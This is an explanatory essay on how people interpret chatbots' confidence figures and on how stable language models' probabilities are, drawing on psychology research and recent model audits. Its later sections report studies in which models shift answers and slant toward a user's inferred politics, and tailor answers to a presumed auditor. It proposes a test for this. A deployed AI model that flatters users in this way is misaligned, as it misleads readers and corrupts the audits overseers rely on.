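People should trust a chatbot's answers when they are likely to be right and doubt them otherwise, so more trust isn't always better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's explanations of its answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They generally overestimated it, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then matched the wording to the probability that the model internally gave its answer, so that less probable answers began with more doubtful language. This brought people's estimates closer to the model's accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

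Studies of displayed confidence scores have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who saw an AI system's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. A single uncertainty score for each answer made participants less sure of their own answers but no more likely to agree with the model. Separate scores for each step of the reasoning made them check less themselves, and highlighting the uncertain words made them agree with the model more. None of these displays reliably made participants more accurate.

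A confidence score can improve accuracy only if the user has something better to fall back on when the score is low. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions where it is confident and on 50% of the rest, with equal numbers of each. Someone who always follows it is right 70% of the time. If they ignore the unconfident answers and use their own judgment instead, their total rises to 75% if they would be right 60% of the time alone, but falls to 65% if they would be right only 40% of the time. Most people asking about hard medical questions would probably do worse on their own, as would many people asking how a pandemic began. For them, a stated probability of 60% is useful mainly because it can keep them from becoming 95% sure.

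The largest recent experiment suggests that people respond only weakly to such numbers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some saw a confidence of 85% or 30% with the answer, while others saw a label such as "high" or "low", a list of sources, or no indicator. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of five and low-confidence answers at 3.62. This gap didn't differ significantly between formats, so people who saw 30% probably still thought the answer fairly accurate. Percentages also led to slightly less initial trust than labels, by about 0.13 standard deviations.

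Interviews with eight users suggest one reason. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so users didn't need to.

Participants trusted the chatbot a little less at first when it admitted doubt, but they lost more trust when it was confident and wrong. Their trust fell by 1.42 points on average when they learned that an answer was wrong, and it fell further after a high-confidence answer. Because the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct, the experiment couldn't show whether a well-calibrated score helps people rely on the right answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) finds that real models are overconfident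 on average, especially on hard questions.

A model's confidence can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI system was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Whether the advice was correct affected their confidence less.

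In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading AI responses worded with low, medium or high confidence. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Low-confidence responses more often pushed people away from the AI's position, frequently because those people had misunderstood which side the AI was on. A chatbot that gives a claim a 30% chance should therefore also say that the claim is probably false.

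An AI system can influence people on political subjects even when it reaches no conclusion. In two experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people discussed true and false political headlines with chatbots assigned an ideology. The conversations changed how much people trusted the headlines, whether or not the chatbot shared their politics, and even when its information was wrong or inconclusive. Some readers might likewise treat an answer of "50%" as a reason to change their minds.

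People may not discover on their own that a chatbot's answers are poor. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that reliance on AI advice was high from the start and stayed high unless participants learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, models changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time in the final trials, and of confident ones 44% of the time. The rate fell to about chance (21%) only when participants were already confident and saw that the model was consistently unhelpful. Someone who asks a chatbot how likely a particular explanation of COVID-19's origin is may never get such feedback, whether the chatbot answers 25% or 95%.

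## Gun-control data, forbidden base rates and resistance to numbers

When a subject divides the political parties, readers' politics can affect whether they understand a figure. Some readers also object to certain figures even when they accept them as accurate.

### One table, two labels

In spring 2013, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 US adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. Some participants read that the table came from a trial of a skin cream. Others read that it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the numbers. One version of the gun table looked like this:

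| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

At first glance the ban seems to have backfired. Crime rose in three times as many cities with a ban as it fell in (223 against 75), and it rose in twice as many cities with a ban as without one (223 against 107). But the first comparison ignores the cities without a ban, and the second ignores the fact that the table contains more cities with a ban. The right method is to compare the share of cities in each row where crime fell:

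$$\frac{75}{223+75}=25\% \qquad \frac{21}{107+21}=16\%$$

Crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, so this table is evidence for gun control. For other participants, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, so the same numbers were evidence against it. They did the same with the skin cream.

59% of participants got the problem wrong. With the skin cream, people who scored in the top tenth on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) were right 75% of the time, and party made no difference. With the gun ban, the top tenth were right only 57% of the time, and party made a large difference. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favored their side than when it went against it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

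Kahan and colleagues explain this with a theory called identity-protective cognition, which says that people interpret evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their own group. One voter's opinion about gun bans has practically no effect on crime, but a voter whose opinion the group rejects can lose friends or even work. Voters therefore risk more by disagreeing with their group than by misreading the evidence. Numerate people are better able to avoid that disagreement, because they can do the division, and they do it only when a quick look at the table gives an unwelcome answer. The theory applies only to facts that have come to signal group membership, and Kahan and colleagues say such facts are rare, since Americans don't divide by party over questions like whether antibiotics work.

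If the theory is right, a chatbot that states probabilities would have the least success with the readers best able to understand them. But the original evidence for that was imprecise, because the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

### Replications and prior beliefs

Most later studies have not found that numeracy widens the partisan gap. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that replicated the result in Australia, six papers that did not find it and three with mixed results. The philosophy paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* calls the science "hardly settled".

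Two of the original researchers had responded to early failed replications by pointing to their small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that it would meet this objection. They kept the numbers in the table and used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them, and the partisan gap was the same size at every level of numeracy. On gun control alone, the gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original pattern, but the difference between the halves was not statistically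 significant.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also found that people favored results that fitted their attitudes. More numerate participants were better at telling two invented studies apart, but the data were inconclusive about whether numeracy changed how strongly attitudes influenced their judgments.

Even where a partisan gap exists, party loyalty may not be the cause. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* that party is often correlated with what people already believe about the facts. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* makes a related criticism of experiments that switch a study's result, as this one did. Researchers can randomly assign the tables people see, but not their parties or earlier beliefs.

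Invented figures show how prior beliefs could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the study will favor a ban, and that a quick look at a table gives the right answer 80% of the time. The quick look suggests that the ban backfired. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that this impression is right is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}=31\%$$

so it makes sense to check. For a reader who was 90% sure the study would go against the ban, the chance is 97%, and checking seems pointless. Neither reader is protecting an identity. Only people who can do the division gain from checking, so the gap between the two readers would grow with numeracy.

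The data on this explanation conflict. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 people recruited online and found no sign that numeracy widened the gap between the parties. When they grouped people by prior belief instead, numeracy did widen the gap between groups, even on the skin-cream problem, where nobody has a political identity to protect. That problem was meant to be neutral, but 57% of those asked about it expected a new skin cream to make rashes worse. The analysis by prior belief was also unplanned, and participants got the problem right only half the time, no better than guessing. In Stagnaro and colleagues' better sample, allowing for prior beliefs reduced the effect of party only from 9 points to 8. Prior beliefs could still explain some of the remaining effect if the survey measured them imprecisely.

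On current evidence, politics probably has a modest effect on how people read a table, though researchers haven't separated the possible reasons, and skill with numbers usually helps. All these experiments made readers do the arithmetic. A chatbot can do it for them and write that crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of those without. Yu and Opfer tried something similar by drawing each row of the table as a line of the same length, divided between rises and falls. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, with similar gains for the gun-control and skin-cream questions.

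### Whether figures bring the camps together

A reader who understands a figure may still refuse to believe it, or believe it and not care. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that refusal is less common than people think. Across many survey experiments, he finds that people on opposite sides of an issue usually move a little in the same direction when they see the same evidence, and seldom move the other way.

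Two camps can revise their beliefs in the same direction without getting closer to agreement. Suppose both accept a study whose result is twice as probable if gun bans reduce crime as if they don't. The table gives each camp's probability that bans reduce crime, for two possible starting points.

| | Before | After | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters / opponents | 80% / 20% | 89% / 33% | 60 points | 56 points |
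| Supporters / opponents | 50% / 5% | 67% / 10% | 45 points | 57 points |

In the second row everyone has reasoned correctly, yet the camps are further apart. A chatbot's figures could make both camps better informed without making them agree, so a persistent gap between them is poor evidence that readers ignored the numbers.

Better factual information often doesn't change political attitudes. PsyPost's *People who lack cognitive reflectiveness* reports a 2022 study in which fact-checks seemed to correct false beliefs about fraud in the 2020 US election but did not change attitudes toward the attack on the Capitol that those beliefs had motivated. When Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) told Americans the true size of the immigrant population, people's estimates improved but their views on immigration hardly changed.

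People can rationally accept a fact without changing their policy view if that view never depended on the fact. Someone who regards carrying a gun as a right can accept that a ban would reduce crime and still oppose it. A chatbot's stated probability should be judged by whether it brings readers' own probabilities closer to what the evidence supports, rather than by whether it changes votes.

### Taboo trade-offs

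Some people reject a calculation because they think nobody should make it. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied this reaction in five experiments in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods such as money. A taboo trade-off is one that weighs a sacred value against such goods. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a price on their children find the question offensive, not just hard to answer.

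In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old named Johnny or on equipment and salaries. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 1.5 when the director quickly chose to save Johnny, but 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. It was highest, at 5.7, when he chose the equipment and salaries after long thought. When he had to choose between two dying children, participants preferred him to take his time. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because both sides are sacred.

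Advisers who state a range or a percentage usually lose little trust, but participants thought less of the director for treating the question as open. Readers could react the same way to a chatbot that answers "12%" to a question they consider settled, even if they agree that the claim is probably false.

Groups differ over what they hold sacred. Liberal, conservative and socialist students were all angry about buying and selling things like votes and adoption rights, while libertarians barely minded. In another experiment, Christian fundamentalists objected strongly to suggestions that small accidents, such as Joseph leaving Mary, could have changed the life of Jesus, but not when the same reasoning was applied to ordinary people. Measuring a policy's effect also requires estimating what would have happened without it, so causal forecasts can meet this kind of resistance too.

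### Forbidden base rates

Tetlock and colleagues use the term "forbidden base rate" for a statistic that a good Bayesian would use without hesitation but that deeply offends a religious or political community. In their main example, 199 students read a story about an executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fire or burglary damaged 10% of houses each year in three of the towns and under 1% in the other three. Some students also learned that the high-risk towns were 85% Black, and others that they were 85% white.

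Students with liberal views on race were more supportive of charging every town the same price when the high-risk towns were mostly Black than when they were mostly white or the story didn't mention race. They were also the angriest when the executive refused to insure the mostly Black towns. Conservatives' answers did not depend on the towns' racial makeup.

The liberal students said that the company shouldn't use the risk statistics even if they were true. They were no more likely than others to say that the statistics were wrong, or that equal prices would make more money in the long run. So a more accurate number, or a better explanation of where it came from, would not have answered their objection.

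In a second experiment, 330 participants set the price themselves for a homeowner in a high-risk part of Columbus, Ohio. The table shows each neighborhood's yearly fire risk and the premiums at which the company would make a fair profit:

| Neighborhood | Yearly chance of fire | Premium by risk | Same premium for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $430 |
| Medium risk | 1 in 500 | $200 | $430 |
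| High risk | 1 in 100 | $1,000 | $430 |

Some participants then learned that the high-risk neighborhood was 70% Black and the low-risk one 10% Black. Liberals cut their price by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. Eleven participants, nine of them conservatives, raised theirs. Liberals who had used the risk figures before learning about race also became more eager to attend events such as a rally for racial equality, which Tetlock and colleagues interpret as an attempt to cleanse themselves morally.

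If an insurer ignores the base rate and charges everyone the same price, the high-risk homeowner saves $570, and the low-risk homeowner pays $330 more than their own risk would justify. People can reasonably consider this fair, but they need the fire statistics to know who is paying extra. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. Describing the insurance problem as a choice between two kinds of unfairness might have the same effect, although a skilled advocate could use the same technique to make almost anything sound acceptable.

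These participants were students in the 1990s judging a business decision in invented stories. The experiments don't show how people would react to a chatbot that reported the fire statistics and let someone else set the price.

### Professors' confidence in taboo conclusions

Many experts may keep their opinions on an offensive claim to themselves, which makes it harder for a chatbot to report what experts think. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, including Tetlock, interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were most taboo in their field, and listed ten. They then asked professors at leading universities how confident they were in each, from 0 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true). Six of the ten are below.

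| Conclusion | Average confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution | 66 | 28 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 32 |
| US social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 30 |
| Gender bias is not the main reason women are underrepresented in science and engineering | 45 | 28 |
| Genes explain at least 10% of the variance in race differences in intelligence test scores | 29 | 29 |
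| Demographic diversity at work often leads to worse performance | 21 | 24 |

For every conclusion, at least one professor answered 0 and at least one answered 100. On most of these claims, the professors' answers were about as scattered as numbers picked at random between 0 and 100, which would have a standard deviation of 29. An average of 52 in such a group is a poor guide to the evidence. The average also depends on who answers. On evolved sex differences, men averaged 75 and women 53.

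The averages are not probabilities a chatbot could quote. Only 470 of the 4,603 professors invited took part, and nearly all of them placed themselves at the political center or left of it. The survey did not test their knowledge of each subject, and the British Psychological Society notes that some ratings may reflect opinion more than expertise.

For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who believed the claim were more reluctant to say what they thought than those who doubted it. The exception was the claim about discrimination against Black people in academia, where the doubters were more reluctant. Tenured professors held back as much as untenured ones, perhaps because tenure doesn't protect them from what they feared most, such as attacks on social media and ostracism by colleagues.

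This reluctance can mislead outsiders about the consensus. Suppose 40 of 100 professors believe a claim and half of them say so in public, while 90% of the 60 who disbelieve it speak up. The public record then shows 20 believers and 54 disbelievers, so support looks like 27% instead of 40%. A language model that learned about the field from public statements would make the same error. Anonymous surveys reduce the error, but they only measure how many professors believe the claim, not whether it is true.

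### When a number can wrong someone

Some philosophers, including Rima Basu, think that a belief can wrong a person even when statistics support it. A common example involves the Black historian John Hope Franklin. While he was hosting a dinner at a Washington club, a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black people in the building may well have been staff. Franklin was still entitled to have her look at him as an individual, and if she had, she would have seen that he wasn't wearing the staff uniform.

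The objection is strong when someone uses a group's figure to judge one person, especially if better evidence about that person is easy to get. If an employer asks a chatbot how likely a job applicant is to commit a crime, given only the applicant's race, the chatbot should decline to give a number. The group statistic is a poor guide to the individual, and an answer would encourage the employer to treat the applicant unfairly.

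The objection that a probability passes judgment on people is much weaker for most politically disputed claims. A probability that gun bans reduce crime, or that a minimum wage reduces employment, doesn't judge anybody. Claims about average differences between groups fall in between, because readers may apply them to individuals even if the chatbot advises against it. A 25% chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, however, is also a 25% chance that a few identifiable scientists set off a pandemic, and a careless reader may remember only the accusation. That is a reason to also state the 75% chance that there was no leak, but not to withhold the estimate from everyone.

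A chatbot can answer part of the objection by separating a fact from its use. For example, it could report that houses in one neighborhood burn ten times as often as houses in another and add that this doesn't settle what insurers should charge. The liberal students in Tetlock and colleagues' study accepted the statistics, so they might accept such an answer, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that even publishing the figure does harm.

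Refusing to answer also tells the reader something. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the evidence supports some offensive claim. The reader also believes that the chatbot refuses half the time when the evidence does support such a claim, but only 5% of the time when it doesn't. After a refusal, the odds that the evidence supports the claim are

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.5}{0.05}=\frac{30}{7}$$

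or 81%. The refusal has made the offensive claim look far more credible, even if the figure the chatbot withheld was 2%.

A chatbot can avoid sending this signal by deciding which kinds of question to refuse before it works out any answers, and by refusing them whichever way the evidence points. For example, it could decline every request to estimate an individual's behavior from their race, even when the answer would be flattering. Readers who understood the rule would then learn nothing about the answer from a refusal. But when the rule covers a general factual claim, the chatbot won't correct a reader who is 95% sure of something false.

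## How stable language models' probabilities are

A chatbot may give a different probability for the same claim when someone rewords the question or mentions a political party. Forecasting contests don't test for this, and if the claim never resolves, no outcome will show which answer was closer to the truth.

### Three ways to get a number

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways to get a probability from a language model. Their example is the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

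- **Ask for it.** The researcher asks how confident the model is, and it writes "75%".
- **Read the probability of its next word.** A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then picking one. The researcher asks "True or false?" and reads off the probability of "True".
- **Sample many answers and count.** The researcher asks who directed the film 100 times. If 40 answers name Fincher, the model's confidence is about 40%.

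The three methods can give very different probabilities. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested all three on one mid-sized model, using 1,500 short factual questions with 16 sampled answers each. Asking and reading the next word both gave near-certainty for almost every answer, right or wrong, while counting gave results across the whole range. Counting gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 83% of the time, compared with 60% for the next word and 56% for asking. Guessing would give 50%.

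Counting repeated answers is less suited to disputed claims. Someone who is 70% sure that a virus came from an animal will say "an animal" every time you ask, so counting would give 100%.

The count also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. For a one-word answer with two options, the odds at temperature *T* are

$$\text{odds}_T = (\text{odds}_1)^{1/T}$$

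Changing the temperature setting changes the probability of a model's answer, even though the model itself stays the same. If "True" has a probability of 75% at a temperature of 1, it has a probability of 90% at 0.5 and 63% at 2. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, but add that nobody has explained why the mix of answers should match a credence even at that setting.

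Keeling and Street doubt that any of the three methods reliably measures what a model believes. A stated "75%" is one of several figures the model could have written, and a system trained to imitate human writing can produce it without believing anything. Next-word probabilities apply to words rather than claims, so they are not themselves credences, or degrees of belief in a claim. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a statement it is processing is true, but that activity may not be a belief, or may not come in degrees.

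Readers can use a model's numbers without settling whether they count as probabilities, just as Scott Alexander was willing to call forecasters' numbers "shmrobabilities" and keep using them. But the numbers have to be consistent. If the model's answer changes with every rewording of the question, a reader has no reason to rely on the one they got.

### A claim and its denial

The simplest coherence test checks whether the probabilities a model assigns to a claim and its denial sum to 100%. This test works even for disputed questions such as the origin of COVID-19.

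Suppose a model gives 60% to "the virus escaped from a laboratory" and, in a separate conversation, 55% to "the virus did not escape from a laboratory". In de Finetti's terms, these probabilities amount to a price of 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the virus escaped, and 55 cents for one that pays $1 if it didn't. Someone who sold both tickets at those prices would collect $1.15 and pay out exactly $1, a sure profit of 15 cents. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by dividing this profit by the total stake, here $2 for two $1 tickets, which gives 7.5 cents per dollar. This is also the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent. Lowering each by 7.5 points gives 52.5% and 47.5%.

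The corrected pair is more accurate whatever the truth is. The table adds up the squared errors of the two answers.

| Stated probabilities | If the virus escaped | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 0.463 | 0.563 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.451 | 0.551 |

Incoherence also matters politically, because the two camps may ask the question in opposite ways. For example, a reader who suspects a lab leak might ask whether the virus escaped from a lab and get 60%, while a reader who doubts it might ask whether the leak theory is false and get 55%. Both would conclude that they are probably right, even though the chatbot had no information about either of them.

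Models differ widely on such tests. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a model with publicly available weights, on 480 pairs of statements, some of them about whether medical passages supported a "yes", a "no" or neither. The model's next-word probabilities for a statement and its denial should add up to 100%, but the total was off by 29 percentage points on average, and was usually too low. In 196 pairs, the model leaned towards "no" on both the statement and its denial. When the researchers asked it to state probabilities instead, the total was off by 12 points and tended to be too high. They had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning; leaving it on might have reduced the errors.

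GPT-5 did far better in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). When asked how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump each were to win certain states in 2020, it gave pairs of probabilities that almost always summed to exactly 100%. People's pairs missed 100% by an average of 25 points. But GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could have subtracted its earlier answer from 100%. It made more mistakes on combinations of results. It rated two results together as more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible, in 19% of combinations, compared with 59% for people.

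Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on related questions about the next day's share prices, asking each question in a fresh session, as happens when different users ask. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, and the more coherent models also tended to forecast better. Repeating a question is a poor test by itself. The model they studied most closely gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, yet its answers to different questions were still inconsistent with each other.

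Rewording alone can change a model's confidence. When Matta and colleagues asked for the same fact in two wordings, confidence measured by counting differed by 16 points on average. In 31% of cases, the model was also more confident about a two-step question than about its second step asked separately with the first step's answer supplied. For example, a model might be more confident about where the director of *Fight Club* was born than about where David Fincher was born.

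### What happens when the user's politics show

Researchers who test chatbots for political bias usually give them a fixed questionnaire, and they usually find a lean to the left. Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel suspected that this result depends partly on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), they collected 30,990 responses to three standard questionnaires from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". Others presented the asker as a progressive Democrat or didn't identify the asker.

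The table's middle column gives the share of 500 survey questions, those on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, where a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats. The range runs from the model with the lowest share to the one with the highest. For the last column, Törnberg and Schimmel took 30 of the most divisive questions and asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

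| User in the prompt | Closer to Democrats | Model expects user to want the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

On the study's main measure, the models shifted eight times as far for a conservative user as for a progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest this is because the models already treat an unnamed user as someone on the left. When asked to describe that user, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. If this explanation is right, a bias audit measures both the model's own lean and how it adjusts to the presumed auditor.

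The models still lean left when the prompt doesn't identify the user, which leaves their answers less room to move further left. The prompt is also ambiguous, since a model could treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one.

Users can reveal their politics by naming their group or by arguing for a view. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested these two signals separately and together on 13 models. They paired each of 450 policy dilemmas with a neutral news item. Each model saw the item alone or with a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, or both. Three AI judges then rated how far left or right each reply was. The combined effect of the two signals was usually smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The models most influenced by opinions were not necessarily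 those most influenced by group labels. A developer who tests only for stated opinions could therefore miss a model that reacts to information about the user in its memory.

Word choice can also signal a user's politics. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues asked ten models the same questions in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger average effect, 1.14 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.74 for vocabulary. But questions with different assumptions make different claims, so a model might reasonably answer them differently.

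The effect was much smaller when ordinary questions were sent from real users' accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives preliminary results for 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, recruited just before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, tariffs and voting through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were needed because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without knowing whether memory was on.

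Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, so a typical answer with memory was more favorable to that party than about 54% of answers without it. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

Memory can only have this effect if it reveals something about the user's politics. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 people, then had them rate political explanations that a model wrote with and without that history. With the history, the explanations reflected a person's views more closely only when the model could infer those views from the chats.

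### From slant to factual probabilities

These experiments measured opinions or slant, and a change in either may be harmless. "Should the country admit more immigrants?" has no factual answer, and a chatbot that covers the arguments a conservative user cares about may just be helpful. But the user's party is no evidence about whether immigration lowered wages in a particular city. If a Republican is as likely to ask about a city where it did as about one where it didn't, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model's probability should not change.

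Slant and probability can also change separately. A chatbot could give every reader the same 25% chance of a laboratory leak but describe the Wuhan laboratory at length to one reader and the market to another. Someone who checked only the probability would miss this difference, and someone who rated only the slant could miss a change in the probability from 20% to 30%.

A few studies come closer to testing the probability a model gives. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes from the user to their share-price questions. The notes that increased incoherence most were "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and one expressing optimism. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% increased it. One likely reason is that mentioning 70% raises the probabilities of both an event and its opposite. Andrews and Sarkar did not measure how far each probability moved towards 70%, and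 their questions were not about politically disputed claims.

Models' factual estimates can differ by party even when the prompt doesn't mention a user. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' predictions of the 2024 presidential candidates' favorability with polls. Many models predicted that 60% to 80% or more of people viewed Kamala Harris favorably, while polls showed a nearly even split. Errors about Trump were smaller, at 5% to 10%, and their direction depended on the poll. The paper suggests that the models may have had less information about Harris, which could produce the same pattern without any political lean.

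A user's politics could also change a model's probability by changing which sources it finds, even if the model weighs every source fairly. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested AI agents that search for sources. When an agent's memory identified the user as a Republican, its first three cited sources shifted to the right, by about as much as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that identified the user as a Democrat had a much smaller effect. CITP found no substantial difference in ChatGPT's sources, so the effect may depend on the system. Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment showed that political cues can change a factual estimate, but the researchers assigned the political views to the agents, not to a user.

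Testers could measure a consistent partisan skew on questions that resolve. Suppose 40 of 100 claims that Republicans would welcome turn out true, and so do 40 of 100 that Democrats would welcome. If a model gives the Republican-friendly claims an average probability of 36% and the Democratic-friendly claims 46%, it underestimates the former by 4 points and overestimates the latter by 6. If those constant shifts are its only errors, they worsen its Brier score by just (0.04² + 0.06²)/2, or 0.0026, so testers should compare the two groups directly.

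### What a model means by "likely"

A chatbot that avoids percentages has to express probability in words such as "maybe" and "probably not". Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the numbers that people and models attach to such words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some words but not others. Kejriwal (2026), writing about this research in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, says that models and people agree on extremes like "impossible" but differ on hedges. In his example, a model uses "likely" for 80% and a reader takes it to mean 65%. US intelligence rules would allow the word for either figure.

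The numbers also shifted when the researchers changed "he" to "she" in a prompt, or switched from English to Chinese. The tested models are several generations old, so newer ones may use these words differently. A chatbot can avoid the problem by giving the number next to the word.

Newer models still have trouble expressing the right amount of certainty when evidence conflicts, as it does on most disputed claims. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, passages about German and Dutch parties' positions. AI judges scored the answers on accuracy, neutrality and how well their certainty matched the evidence. For the German parties, the overall score averaged 97% when the passages were clear and 80% when they contradicted one another. The models scored lowest on matching their certainty to the evidence.

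### Testing a chatbot's number

A developer or an outside auditor could test a stated probability in five steps:

1. Write a precise claim and its exact denial. "The virus came from an animal" is not the denial of "the virus escaped from a laboratory", because a laboratory could have leaked a virus that it had collected from an animal.
2. Paraphrase each of them five times, using both camps' vocabulary.
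3. Ask every version with no information about the user, then as a Democrat, as a Republican and as someone with an irrelevant trait, such as a gardener.
4. Repeat each question ten times in fresh conversations, so that the model can't copy its earlier answers.
5. Subtract the answers about the denial from 100%, then report the average and the spread.

That makes 5 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 400 answers. Invented results for a laboratory leak might look like this:

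| User | Asked about the claim | Derived from the denial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| Gardener | 31% | 21% | 26% |
| Democrat | 26% | 18% | 22% |
| Republican | 40% | 32% | 36% |

The model's answer would be about 26%, with averages from 18% to 40% depending on who asked and how. Reversing the claim changes the answer by 8 points, and switching the user from Democrat to Republican changes it by 14. The average is the same for the gardener as for a user who gives no information, so the model is reacting to politics and not to personal details in general. To establish sycophancy, the auditor would need to test the model on many claims, including some that Democrats favor, because it might be giving Republicans higher numbers on everything.

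More paraphrases usually help more than more repeats. If answers vary by 6 points (one standard deviation) between paraphrases and by 5 points between repeats, the average of five paraphrases with ten repeats each has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{5}+\frac{5^2}{50}}\approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

Raising the repeats to 100 reduces this only to 2.7 points, while using 20 paraphrases with ten repeats each reduces it to 1.4. The auditor should use the same paraphrases for both parties so that the effects of wording largely cancel.

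This spread measures how much the answer depends on the way people ask. It doesn't measure how uncertain the evidence leaves the claim, since a chatbot that answered 50% to everyone would have no spread. That uncertainty, such as the 10% to 50% range for a laboratory leak, needs a separate estimate.

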